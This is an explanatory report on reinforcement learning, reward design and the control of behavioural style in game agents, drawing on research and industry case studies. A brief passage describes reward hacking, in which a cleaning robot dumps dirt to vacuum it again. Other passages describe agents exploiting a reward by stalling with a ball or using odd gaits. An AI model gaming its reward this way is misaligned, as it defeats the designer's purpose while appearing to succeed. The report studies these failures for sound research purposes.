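# Reward shaping and the control of behavioural style in reinforcement learning agents

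## How a reinforcement learning agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high total numerical reward. Engineers have used it to play board games and video games, control robots and steer balloons through the stratosphere. The reward usually measures an outcome, such as a win or the distance a robot has walked. It seldom measures how the agent achieves that outcome, which is its "behavioural style". A designer who cares about style can add further rewards to the original one, which is one meaning of "reward shaping". The term also has another meaning, and telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how an agent learns from reward.

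### A grid of 25 squares

A small example illustrates most of the vocabulary. An agent starts in the top left corner of a 5 by 5 grid, and its goal is the bottom right corner. At each step it moves one square up, down, left or right, but if it moves into the outer wall, it stays where it is. It receives a reward of -1 for every step, and the run ends when it reaches the goal.

The square the agent stands on is the state, the move it picks is the action, and the change from one state to the next is the transition. One run from start to finish is an episode. The goal lies four squares across and four squares down, so the agent needs at least eight steps to reach it, and its best possible total reward is -8.

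Researchers call a problem of this form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. Transitions can also involve chance. Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, describe a grid like this one in which an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent that always heads for the goal then makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step, so a 5 by 5 crossing takes about ten steps instead of eight. In the simpler grid used here, every move succeeds.

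A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can specify a single action ("in this square, go right") or a probability for each possible action. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent's goal as learning the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

### Return, value and the optimal policy

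The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with a discount on later rewards. If r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Setting γ = 1 means no discounting, and the shortest crossing returns -8. With γ = 0.9 the same crossing returns about -5.7, because the eighth -1 counts for less than half of the first.

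Discounting keeps the total reward finite in tasks that might never end, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes an agent that receives a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that reward is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Murphy also compares values of γ on a short strip of squares with a reward of 1 at the bottom end. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so only the square beside the goal has any value. With γ = 1, an agent in the middle of the strip gets the same return whether it first goes down or up, since it can turn round later. With γ = 0.9, the shortest path is the best one, so the choice of γ partly determines how the agent behaves.

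The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy. A value function lists these numbers for all states. For an agent that always takes a shortest route across the grid, without discounting, it looks like this:

```
-8  -7  -6  -5  -4
-7  -6  -5  -4  -3
-6  -5  -4  -3  -2
-5  -4  -3  -2  -1
-4  -3  -2  -1   0
```

The value of a state depends on the agent's policy. An agent that picks one of the four directions at random at every step needs about 107 steps on average to cross the grid, so the starting square has a value of about -107 for that agent.

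An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return from every starting state. Murphy points out that a problem can have several optimal policies, all with the same value function. The grid has many, since 70 different routes cross it in eight steps, each with a return of -8.

### Learning by trial

The grid has 24 squares in which the agent must choose among four moves, which makes 4²⁴, or about 281 trillion, fixed policies. If the transitions and rewards are known, a computer can find an optimal policy without trying them all, by repeating two steps. Starting with any reasonable policy, it works out the policy's value function, then changes the policy so that in each state it picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. Murphy gives the standard proof that this second step, policy improvement, never makes the policy worse. On the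 5 by 5 grid, one round is enough even from the random policy. Squares nearer the goal already have higher values under that policy, so always moving to the neighbouring square with the highest value gives a shortest route and raises the return from about -107 to -8.

Usually the agent has no such map and must estimate values from its own steps. A common method, temporal difference learning, corrects the estimate V(s) for a state s each time the agent leaves it:

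V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and η is a learning rate that sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which includes one real reward.

Suppose all estimates start at 0, η and γ are both 1, and the agent walks the same eight-step route in every episode. After the first episode, every square before the goal has an estimate of -1. After the second, the last square before the goal is still at -1, which is its true value, and the others are at -2. The starting square reaches its true value of -8 after eight episodes, because information about the distance to the goal moves back one square per episode. In practice η is set well below 1 to average out chance events, so learning takes longer.

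An agent without a map cannot choose an action from state values alone, because it does not know which state each action leads to. Q-learning, a widely used method, therefore estimates a value for every pair of state and action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the agent's best guess in any state is the action with the highest Q. For a grid, the Q values fit in a small table. A video game has too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the values. Policy gradient methods directly adjust a network that outputs action probabilities, making actions that led to high returns more likely. Many practical systems combine such a network with learned value estimates.

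### Exploration and credit assignment

An agent can only learn about actions it tries. Suppose its first successful crossing takes 14 steps. If it always repeats that route, it will collect -14 each time and never discover that -8 was possible. It has to give up some reward now to find out whether something better exists. Researchers call this the tradeoff between exploration and exploitation.

The simplest way for an agent to explore is to act at random some of the time. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. Under Boltzmann exploration, the higher an action's estimated reward, the more likely the agent is to take it. Murphy compares the two rules on a choice between two actions, with ε at 0.1. If the estimated rewards are 5.1 and 4.9, the ε-greedy agent takes the action with the higher estimate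 95% of the time and the Boltzmann agent 55%. If they are 9 and 1, the ε-greedy agent still takes the worse action 5% of the time, while the Boltzmann agent almost never does.

Neither rule helps much when the reward lies at the end of a long sequence of correct choices. A random agent crosses the grid in exactly eight steps about once in 936 attempts, which is tolerable, and it can always recover from a wrong turn. If only one sequence of eight four-way choices led to any reward, the odds of finding it would be one in 65,536, and for sixteen choices about one in 4.3 billion. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states the general result that, with purely random exploration, regret can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start.

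Once an agent has found a reward, it must work out which of its earlier actions earned it. This is the credit assignment problem, which Pignatelli and colleagues trace to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. A return of -12 on the grid shows that four steps were wasted but not which four. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example in which the agent chooses between two actions in every state, but the first choice alone decides whether it will reach the reward. The later choices are irrelevant, yet they come closer in time to the reward and precede it just as reliably. Chance makes the problem harder, since a good outcome may follow a bad decision.

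### Sparse and dense reward

Both problems depend heavily on how often the agent receives reward. A sparse reward comes rarely, and a dense reward comes at most steps. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) lists reaching a goal, solving a problem, and winning or losing a game as typical triggers for a sparse reward, and notes that an agent can take an extremely long time to receive its first nonzero reward.

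The grid becomes a sparse-reward problem if the agent gets +1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. If all estimates start at 0, every correction is also 0 until the agent first reaches the goal, so it can wander for a hundred steps and learn nothing. When it reaches the goal, only the estimate for the last square before the goal changes. If γ is 0.9, η is 1 and the agent always takes the same eight-step route, the starting square's estimate stays at 0 for seven episodes and rises to about 0.48 in the eighth.

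The original reward of -1 per step is dense by this definition, but it isn't very informative, because the agent receives the same -1 for a step towards the goal as for a step into the wall. Murphy's example of a more informative dense reward is a score for how closely the current state resembles the goal.

### What is wanted and what teaches

The optimal policies in both versions of the grid are exactly those that take a shortest route, whether the agent receives −1 per step or receives 1 at the goal with γ = 0.9. But learning proceeds differently. With a reward of −1 per step, a Q-learning agent lowers its value estimate for every move it tries, so the untried moves, still at 0, look better and it goes on to try them. With a reward only at the goal, all the estimates stay at 0 until the agent first gets there, so they give it no reason to prefer one move to another.

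A reward expresses what the designer wants by determining which policies are best. It is also a teaching signal, which affects how soon the agent finds such a policy, if it finds one at all. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) allows for both roles by treating the designer and the agent as separate parties. The designer, who may be able to observe more than the agent can, supplies a learning signal that reflects the designer's preferences. *Tiered Reward* (2022) likewise separates deciding which behaviour is preferable from choosing a reward that produces it, and adds that some policies cannot be conveyed through a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

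In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) blames badly specified rewards for both slow learning and unwanted behaviour. He adds that many researchers never encounter these problems because they work on benchmarks that come with a reward already written. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems in which a language model writes and revises the reward, gives an example of each problem.

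A reward can fail to teach the task. In one experiment, a language model wrote eight different rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button, and each reward was used to train a policy with the same algorithm for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. A reward can also permit unnatural behaviour. On a benchmark where simulated humanoid robots had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of whom co-wrote the paper, so the scores are rough. But the researchers also scripted two policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned a comparable reward. This shows that the benchmark's reward permits odd gaits, and that they are not just a product of the training algorithm.

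### Two practices called "reward shaping"

"Reward shaping" can mean adding reward to help an agent learn a task sooner, ideally without changing which policies are best. It can also mean adding reward to change how the agent behaves after training.

The confusion is easy to understand because in both cases the agent trains on R + F, where R is the task reward, which scores what the agent is meant to achieve, and F is the added reward. This report uses "shaping reward" only for an F meant to speed up learning, and "style reward" only for an F meant to change the trained agent's behaviour. On the grid, a shaping reward might be a bonus for moving closer to the goal, with a matching deduction for moving away. A style reward might be a penalty of 0.1 for every turn. The state would then have to include the direction of the last move, and only two of the eight-step routes would still be optimal,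 the ones that follow the edge of the grid and turn once.

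## What behavioural style is and how it is measured

An agent's behavioural style consists of the features of its behaviour that can vary while the task stays the same. One such feature is the number of turns in its route. The shortest routes across the grid all earn the same return, but some turn only once and others turn up to seven times.

Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that style arises only where there is more than one viable path to success. Lin contrasts this with unrestricted Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game with a known winning strategy for black. When a player follows that strategy, the moves no longer reflect any preference. Chess and Go also have perfect strategies in theory, but nobody can compute them, so players still differ in how they approach the game. Lin also excludes from style anything that does not affect decisions, such as background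 music that a player hears but does not act on.

### Two published definitions

Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, describe game-playing agents at Electronic Arts by their skill and their style. Skill is how efficiently an agent completes its task. Style, which they admit is "vaguely defined", is how a player engages with the game and what makes the player enjoy it. In their examples from a shooting game, a sniper waits in a good spot for enemies to appear, an aggressive player goes after them, an exploratory player visits as many places as possible, and a sneaky player pursues objectives while avoiding combat.

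The Sony paper *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) compares a style to an adverb that modifies a verb. A robot might clean quietly because a baby is asleep, or quickly because guests are about to arrive, but in both cases it cleans. The paper argues against treating "cleaning quietly" and "cleaning quickly" as two tasks, because that plays down what they have in common. It also hides the range in between, and a user may want the robot to be only fairly quiet.

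The two definitions differ on speed. For Capobianco and colleagues, speed is a style because "quickly" is an adverb. But a robot that cleans the same room in half the time is more efficient, which Zhao and colleagues would call skill. The right label depends on whether the task was to clean the room or to clean it as fast as possible.

### Skill, goals, side effects and safety

An agent's skill at a task and its behavioural style can vary independently. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, trained agents to control a simulated robot hand and scored how closely its movements resembled recordings of people doing the same tasks. A score of 1 means the agent's movements were as close to people's as people's are to one another's, and 0 means they were no closer than those of an agent that acts at random. On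 a hammering task, one agent drove the nail in every time but scored -0.03 for the sequence of positions it went through. Another agent, which could use only short sequences of movements learned from people, scored 0.64 but never drove the nail in.

Style also differs from goals, side effects and safety rules. If the cleaning robot sorts the toys when its job was to vacuum the floor, it has a different goal, however quietly it works. If it scratches a table leg, the scratch is a side effect, meaning a change to the world that the task did not call for. A safety rule, such as stopping whenever a child is within a metre, is a limit the robot must respect even if the room stays dirty. A user might give up some quietness for speed, but would not trade away the safety rule.

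Reward hacking is different again because the agent does not achieve the designer's purpose, so there is little point in assessing its style. If the robot earns reward for each gram of dirt it picks up, it might learn to empty its bag onto the floor and vacuum up the same dirt again. It would collect a high reward, but the floor would never get clean.

The same behaviour can fall under several of these headings. An owner may like fast driving as a style, but it can also knock over a vase or break a rule about children.

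### Where the task ends and style begins

If the task is to win and both a sniper and a charging attacker succeed, it is easy to call the difference between them style. It is harder when one of them wins less often. Capobianco and colleagues accept that a style can reduce performance, for example when a character fights a strong enemy with a weak weapon. A definition that allowed only equally successful behaviours would exclude many of the styles that people ask for. They think the user should decide how much success to give up.

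The same driving can count as a style, a weakness or a skill, depending on the task. A racing driver who spares the tyres laps more slowly, which is a weakness if the task is to set the fastest possible lap. In a long race, healthier tyres can delay a pit stop, so sparing them may be part of the skill. If the task is just to complete the race, sparing the tyres is a style, even though it makes laps slower.

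Another hard case is a game character that reaches its goal while scraping along a wall. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) noticed frequent wall collisions in agents that navigated well. The agents' reward covered progress, speed, arrival and falling off the map, but not contact with walls, so relative to this reward the collisions were a matter of style. Avoiding them would be a skill in a game where each collision reduced the character's health. For a real delivery robot, collisions would be side effects and possibly safety violations.

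Where the designer draws this line does not affect training, because the agent learns from the sum R + F. A penalty for touching walls has the same effect in either term. The choice does affect how people describe the result. They would say the scraping agent performs poorly if wall contact belongs to the task, and otherwise that it performs well in an ugly style. One way to decide is to ask whether the designer would still count a run without the feature as a success.

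By that test, even some of the styles Zhao and colleagues list count as styles only for certain tasks. Their exploratory player actively avoids combat, which is a style if the task is to play through the level but closer to a different goal if the task is to defeat the enemies.

### Counting features by hand

The simplest way to measure a style is to count a behaviour that goes with it, such as turns on the grid. For shooting games, Lin lists the ratio of kills to deaths, the frequency of headshots and the timing of reloads. Such measures are easy to interpret and need little data, but someone who knows the game has to choose them, and they rarely carry over to another game.

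A hand-made measure is also only a proxy for the style. Frequent headshots may indicate a sniper, or just a player with good aim. An agent can have few wall collisions because it steers well or because it barely moves. A very abstract style, such as "human-like", needs a longer list of proxies than a more concrete one.

Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, list signs that give bots away, including pixel-perfect aim, very fast reactions and picking up items without looking at them. Removing these signs is often not enough, because a bot without its precise aim may play too badly to be convincing. People also do things that serve no purpose in the game. Świechowski and Ślęzak give an example that a designer listing human habits would be unlikely to think of: when a character in a *Diablo* game leaves a trail of ice, players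 may use it to draw shapes on the ground.

### Measuring distance from recorded play

Another approach is to record how two players behave and calculate how different the recordings are. Zhao and colleagues propose a style distance based on how often each player uses particular sequences of actions. For example, suppose one route across a grid goes right four times and then down four times, while another alternates between right and down. Both routes have four moves in each direction, so counting single actions can't distinguish them, but counting overlapping pairs can. The first route has three right-right pairs, three down-down pairs and one right-down pair, and the second has four right-down pairs and three down-right pairs, so only one pair in seven matches. The proposed distance combines such comparisons for sequences of several lengths, and a parameter sets how much the longer ones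 count.

Action sequences alone can mislead if the players were in different situations. Someone who met no enemies will have fired no shots, whatever their style. The playstyle distance introduced in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (2021) therefore groups similar game screens and compares what the players do in comparable states. *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* (2024) refines this metric and reports over 90% accuracy at telling playstyles apart in two racing games and seven Atari games, using fewer than 512 pairs of screen and action, which is less than half an episode. The 2021 metric assumes that each set of recordings contains a single style, so it will blend the two styles of an agent that is cautious in one half of a game and reckless in the other.

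To measure human-likeness, researchers compare an agent with recordings of people. Guo and colleagues did this in two ways. Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses two recordings until they line up as well as possible, then measures the remaining difference, so an agent is not penalised just for moving at another pace. The Wasserstein distance ignores order and compares how the agent's states or actions are distributed overall with how the people's are. They converted each distance into a similarity score:

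similarity = 1 − (agent − human) / (random − human)

The three terms are the distances from human recordings to the agent, to other human recordings and to a randomly acting agent. If these distances are 20, 10 and 50, the similarity is 0.75. A negative score means the agent is further from human behaviour than the randomly acting agent is.

These scores depend on who made the recordings and how many people did. Guo and colleagues had 25 human recordings per task and kept a tenth of them, two or three, for testing. Świechowski and Ślęzak point out that the goal is vague, since children, older people, amateurs and professionals all play differently. Averaging over such a varied group can favour an agent that falls between these players and resembles none of them.

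A program can also learn what separates people from bots. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a neural network to tell them apart in a tactical war game. It reached an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.58 for an earlier method that used only numerical features. A score of 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. A bot that such a network classifies as human is human-like in some sense, but the network may rely on differences that no player would notice.

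### Asking human judges

The most direct way to measure whether people find an agent human-like is to ask them. Such studies are modelled on the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine passes if a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that this does not directly test intelligence, because people sometimes behave unintelligently, and some intelligent behaviour, such as very fast arithmetic, is not human-like. The test still suits the study of style because it measures how human-like the behaviour seems. In 2008, Philip Hingston proposed a version for games, the 2K BotPrize, a contest based on the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*.

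Milani and colleagues ran a test of this kind on navigation in a multiplayer combat game, where a character had to jump from an island to the main map and run to one of 16 possible locations. Two of the three agents came from earlier research. The "symbolic" agent received a compact description of the game state, and the "hybrid" agent also received images. Milani and colleagues trained the third with extra penalties for jerky camera movement, wall collisions and slowness, and gave it a finer choice of turning angles. All three learned to reach the goal in about 12 seconds, so differences in skill could not explain the judges' verdicts.

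The judges were paid workers recruited online, 50 for each of the older agents and 92 for the new one. Each watched six pairs of videos, with a person in one video and an agent in the other, and chose which of the two moved more like a human would in the real world. The median judge picked the person in five of six pairs for both older agents, but in only three of six for the new one, as expected from guessing. An agent passed if the 95% confidence interval for the median accuracy included 50%, and only the new agent passed. But all the judges of a given agent saw the same six pairs, so the results are weaker evidence of how the agent would fare in other clips.

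The judges' comments show that the question is hard to ask well. One judge ruled out a character because a real person would be hurt by jumping from such a height. Another thought that briefly bumping into a wall was human, because players get distracted. In a sample of 53 comments, 11 were clearly about how people play video games and only two were clearly about how they move in real life, although the question was about the real world. The other 40 could have been about either.

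Judges' beliefs about machines also affected their verdicts. They mentioned smoothness of movement more than anything else, but less accurate judges more often took it as a sign of a machine. Judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They reported the same median certainty for the symbolic agent, which they usually spotted, as for the new agent, which they didn't. Experience with games didn't predict accuracy either.

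More recent tests have used the simulated robot hand. Guo and colleagues asked 19 judges to compare clips of people with clips of seven agents on four tasks. Their best agent, which chose among short movements learned from people, fooled the judges 39% of the time, compared with 24% for the same learning algorithm without those movements. Random guessing would have given about 50%. The algorithm on its own opened a door in 96% of attempts, but it pressed the handle with the back of the hand, and one judge wrote that the wrist "performed a weird gesture".

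Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) refined the method in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* and tested it with 22 judges. Their best agent fooled the judges 43% of the time, compared with 37% for the best agent of Guo and colleagues. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the judges made only 528 comparisons across ten agents. If these were evenly spread, each agent had about 53, which gives a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. Every agent's clips came from its five best runs out of 25, ranked by success and human-likeness. This selection did not favour any agent, but it means the 43% describes the agent at its best rather than its typical behaviour.

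Judges and distance measures do not always agree. For agents that used human movements, the 2025 study's similarity scores based on the sequence of positions were 0.76 to 0.84 for opening a door but only 0.54 to 0.58 for twirling a pen. Yet every agent fooled the judges most often when twirling the pen. Guo and colleagues suggest that the visual differences in that task are subtle. The camera also affects what judges can see. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite a study in which people assessed bots more accurately from a third-person view than from a first-person one.

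Judges can assess more than whether an agent seems human. For *Breaking Players' expectations* (2025), 102 volunteers watched four videos from a military shooting game and rated the computer-controlled characters' perceived intelligence and believability on separate scales. All of the volunteers had signed up for research by the game company Ubisoft, and 91 were men, so other players might rate the same characters differently.

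## Why game developers and others ask for control over style

Much of the published demand for control over style comes from people who make video games. In *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 people who create game agents (the opponents, teammates and other characters that a computer controls). Seven worked at large studios, four at independent studios and six at research laboratories. The researchers labelled passages from the interviews, which came to more than 21 hours of audio, and grouped the labels into recurring themes, a method called thematic analysis.

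Seven of the 17 people interviewed stressed that designers need control over what an agent does. Interviewees also complained that agents' behaviour is hard to read, that the techniques are difficult for novices, and that trying out a change takes too long. Players need to see what an opponent is about to do so they can respond, and developers need to find out why an agent did something before they can correct it. A developer can look up the rule that made a hand-written character open fire, but a neural network contains no such rule. A novice who wants to change the network's behaviour first has to understand the reward and the learning algorithm.

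Developers usually adjust a learned agent by changing the reward slightly, training the agent again and looking at the result (Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin, 2021, *Acting with Style*). This can take weeks, even with the training spread over many computers. The delay is especially a problem for style, because a person has to watch the agent to judge whether it looks sneaky, whereas a computer can check overnight whether it wins 60% of its matches. If the agent doesn't look sneaky, the cycle starts again.

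Interviews with 17 people can show that a concern exists and why people have it, but not how common it is. The researchers did not choose their interviewees at random, and more than a third worked in laboratories. Seven of the 17 mentioned control, but the other ten may also care about it, since people may not mention what they take for granted.

Game developers still want this control. In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) at the game company Electronic Arts list controllability among seven requirements for learned agents in commercial games. Another requirement is authenticity, meaning that an agent should suit a playful experience and the game's creative vision. They consider it relatively easy to train an agent that plays at a superhuman level and much harder to train an authentic one.

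### Characters, opponents and test players

Most game characters have a part in a story. Aytemiz and colleagues point out that a character that behaves wrongly can break the illusion of a fictional world, just as a misplaced prop can. What counts as wrong depends on the game. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, a blog post about the same project, contrasts a stealth game, in which characters should creep along the edges of buildings, with a game about cyborg warriors, who should charge through the scene, so the same measure of good movement would not suit both.

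The post also shows a character in the combat game *Bleeding Edge* grinding along a wall on its way to a target, which looks jarring. A person controlled that character, but the researchers' own agent did much the same in a simpler test, where it had to get round two walls. The researchers rewarded it for getting closer to the goal as quickly as possible, and the quickest path ran right along the walls.

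An opponent also has to be enjoyable to play against, which is not the same as being strong. Zhao and colleagues note that players may find an opponent with unreasonably fast reactions unfair rather than challenging. A very weak opponent may suit a beginner but becomes dull after a few matches. The developers can't measure players' enjoyment before release, so they rely on designers who play against the agents and report whether the experience is as intended.

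Studios also want agents for playtesting, which means playing an unfinished game to find faults and check that it is fun. Human playtesters are slow and expensive, and agents can play far more sessions. But players differ, and an agent that always takes the fastest route shows little about how the game works for someone who wanders off to look at the scenery.

A survey of designers supports the demand for variety in test agents more than the demand for control. *Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2022) describes the survey, in which 16 game and level designers rated nine characteristics of a testing agent from 1 to 7. The ability to show different types of behaviour averaged 5.87. Control over the agent, rather than autonomy, scored lowest at 4.18, although opinions on it varied more than on any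 other characteristic. The ability to explore beyond what a person had demonstrated scored highest, at 6.81.

An agent that does things nobody planned can help testers find faults, but the same behaviour in a story character could ruin a scene. Testing a variety of play styles still requires some control, because a designer who wants to know how cautious players will fare needs a way to get a cautious agent.

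General-purpose AI models can now act as test players too. *PlayCraft* (2026) describes agents based on models such as GPT-6 that start from a brief instruction, work out a game's rules from screenshots and improve with practice. They use the same controls as people and can report on their experience afterwards. A studio using such an agent may not have to train a new one for each game, but it would still have to make it play like different kinds of people.

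### The people who judge style

People who can tell whether a style is right often cannot change the reward. Aytemiz and colleagues explain that the designers who decide on a game's aesthetics are often not the engineers who program its characters. They think it is unrealistic to expect designers to learn enough reinforcement learning to adjust the code themselves. The survey of 16 designers supports this, since their knowledge of machine learning ranged from very low to low.

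A style is easier to recognise than to describe mathematically. A designer may see at once that a guard moves too eagerly, but an engineer needs something to measure, such as the guard's speed or its distance from the player, and that measure may not capture what bothered the designer. The Microsoft team ran into this problem even in their test with two walls. They could penalise the agent for being close to a wall, but they wanted a more nuanced way of moving that they found hard to put into a formula. They proposed that designers choose between short clips of the agent instead.

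### Four projects at Electronic Arts

The case studies by Zhao and colleagues show how the desired style can affect the choice of method. In *The Sims Mobile*, players guide characters through everyday life, and the designers wanted to know whether the game's careers were similarly difficult. The researchers knew the game's rules exactly and chance played no part, so they did not need a learning agent and instead used A*, an algorithm that searches for the best-scoring sequence of actions leading to a goal. They could represent different objectives by changing the goal and the way the algorithm scored intermediate states. The method is simple, but for each objective it produces the same actions in every run.

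The next project was a mobile game about gathering and spending resources. The designers wanted to see how a competent player would progress in the early stages, and here the researchers used reinforcement learning. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching an early milestone, -1 for attempting an invalid action, such as an upgrade it lacked the resources for, and -0.1 for doing nothing. Some agents had access to the complete state of the game, including a list of valid actions. Those that had only the information a person could see or infer learned more slowly and performed worse, and some of them kept repeating an invalid action.

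This made the researchers wonder whether people had the same trouble. After collecting more feedback from human players, the designers concluded that the game needed clearer visual cues. The agents with complete information were more skilful, but they would not have revealed the problem.

In the third project, an open-world shooting game, style was the main requirement, and the agents did not need any particular level of skill. The designers wanted to test the game with aggressive, sniper, exploratory and sneaky agents, which might also stand in for absent players in a squad.

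Zhao and colleagues decided against a hand-written reward because it was not clear how to write one for imitating an expert's style. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's behaviour, did not look promising either, because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour and the agents would see only a simplified version of a very complex game. Another obstacle was that reinforcement learning often takes thousands of episodes to produce a useful policy.

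A designer played the game in the desired style, and the agent copied the designer's actions. At each moment it looked up which action the designer had taken in a similar situation, after a similar series of moves. If the agent went wrong, the designer could take over and demonstrate something better, and the newest demonstration took precedence. People rarely get stuck on obstacles, so the demonstrations did not show how to get free, and the researchers added simple rules for such cases. They then had this agent play the game to generate more examples, which they used to train a neural network.

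About five minutes of demonstrations and one ordinary processor were enough. By comparison, OpenAI's bot for one-on-one matches in the game *Dota 2* trained on about 300 years of play per day, using 60,000 processor cores. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's bot had to win.

The evidence that the agents captured a style is weaker than the evidence that they needed few resources. The researchers measured how often an agent in training could find a matching action in the demonstrations, and used this as a proxy for similarity of style. But an agent could find a match for every situation and still combine the actions in a way that looks nothing like the designer's play.

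In the last project, a team sports game, the designers wanted computer-controlled teammates that would complement a person's style, for example by defending when the person preferred to attack. The researchers trained agents in a simplified version with two players on each side, using programmed players in place of people. An agent received 1 for scoring and 0.8 for gaining the ball, and lost 1 for conceding a point and 0.8 for losing the ball. An agent with a weak partner learned to attack and scored 54% of all the points in its matches, compared with 20% for its partner.

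The researchers then trained another agent with the same reward but with the attacking agent as its partner. This time the new agent learned to defend. It protected the net, won the ball back and passed it forward, and it scored 26% of the points while its partner scored 50%. The agent's style therefore depended on its teammate as well as on the reward. Zhao and colleagues note that this makes it extremely hard to design a reward for a particular style.

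When they repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, the agent learned to wander with the ball in its own half until time ran out. The programmed opponents never chased the ball there, so neither side scored.

### Surprise and the cost of hand-written rules

A designer who controls a character completely can never be surprised by it. Aytemiz and colleagues recognise that developers have long wanted such surprises. This desire conflicts with the need to keep a fictional world consistent.

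Embark Studios trained the robot enemies in its shooting game *ARC Raiders* to walk, run and stumble instead of playing back fixed animations, as Singh-Blom, the studio's machine learning research lead, explained in the talk *Learning to Move* (2026). In Push Square's *As ARC Raiders Takes Off, Developer Embark Defends Its Use of AI* (2025), Strandberg, the studio's creative chief, praises the "fantastic emergent moments" that result. For example, if a player shoots off a robot's leg, the robot tries to regain its balance. In 80 Level's *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI*, Singh-Blom recalls a video of a robot inside a dome that nobody at the studio knew it could enter.

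But Embark uses learning only for movement. Higher-level decisions, such as where to go, come from more traditional systems, including behaviour trees, which are branching sets of hand-written rules for choosing the next action. According to Gfinity Esports' *ARC Raiders’ AI Isn’t Tracking Your Playstyle, Despite What Players Think*, the design director, Virgil Watkins, says people wrote the combat behaviour, although some players believed the robots were studying their tactics. When the developers see a robot do something interesting, perhaps in a player's video, they build training scenarios that encourage more of it.

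Singh-Blom told 80 Level that five to ten people worked for years on even this limited use of learning, and that the studio almost dropped it several times. One reason was that the animation sometimes did not look good enough. The team felt confident about keeping it only after they adopted adversarial motion priors, a method that rewards movement resembling a set of example motions.

Hand-written rules are readable and give designers direct control, but someone has to anticipate every situation. Sestini and colleagues describe the goalkeeper in the football game *EA SPORTS FC 25*, whose position on the pitch depended on a large set of hand-written states, such as closing down the angle for a striker. The system worked well overall, but players could see the goalkeeper switch suddenly between states, and developers found the system hard to extend. Similarly, soldiers in *Battlefield 6* often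 followed their paths rigidly and failed to react to their surroundings.

The researchers replaced the goalkeeper's positioning rules with a learned policy and kept the rest of the character's program. Playtesters found the new goalkeeper more believable and human-like, and it saved 10% more shots. To make the method practical, the researchers cut the training time from as much as four days to about 12 hours, so that a developer could train a new goalkeeper overnight. If players discover a weakness that makes it easy to score, a targeted correction takes two to four hours. Repeated corrections increase the risk that the network will forget what it learned earlier.

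Sestini and colleagues also argue that experts who are not skilled programmers, such as professional goalkeepers, could define the reward. Aytemiz and colleagues at Microsoft were less optimistic, and thought a single mathematical reward was a poor way to express subtle requirements. Both groups may be right about their own examples. Goalkeepers already have names for much of what they do, and an engineer can measure the angle between a striker and the goal. It is much less obvious what to measure to make a character look stealthy.

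### Etiquette in racing

Style also matters when an agent competes with people who expect good manners. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues trained the agent GT Sophy to race in Sony's game *Gran Turismo Sport* (*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). The agent earned reward for progress along the track and for gaining ground on opponents, and lost reward for leaving the track or hitting a wall.

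Racing drivers must also avoid unfair collisions, but the rules are ambiguous. Human judges, called stewards, review incidents and decide who deserves a penalty. They accept a little accidental contact, and their verdicts depend on context, including how the contact affects the cars involved. The agent received a signal from the game when two cars touched, but no information about who was to blame.

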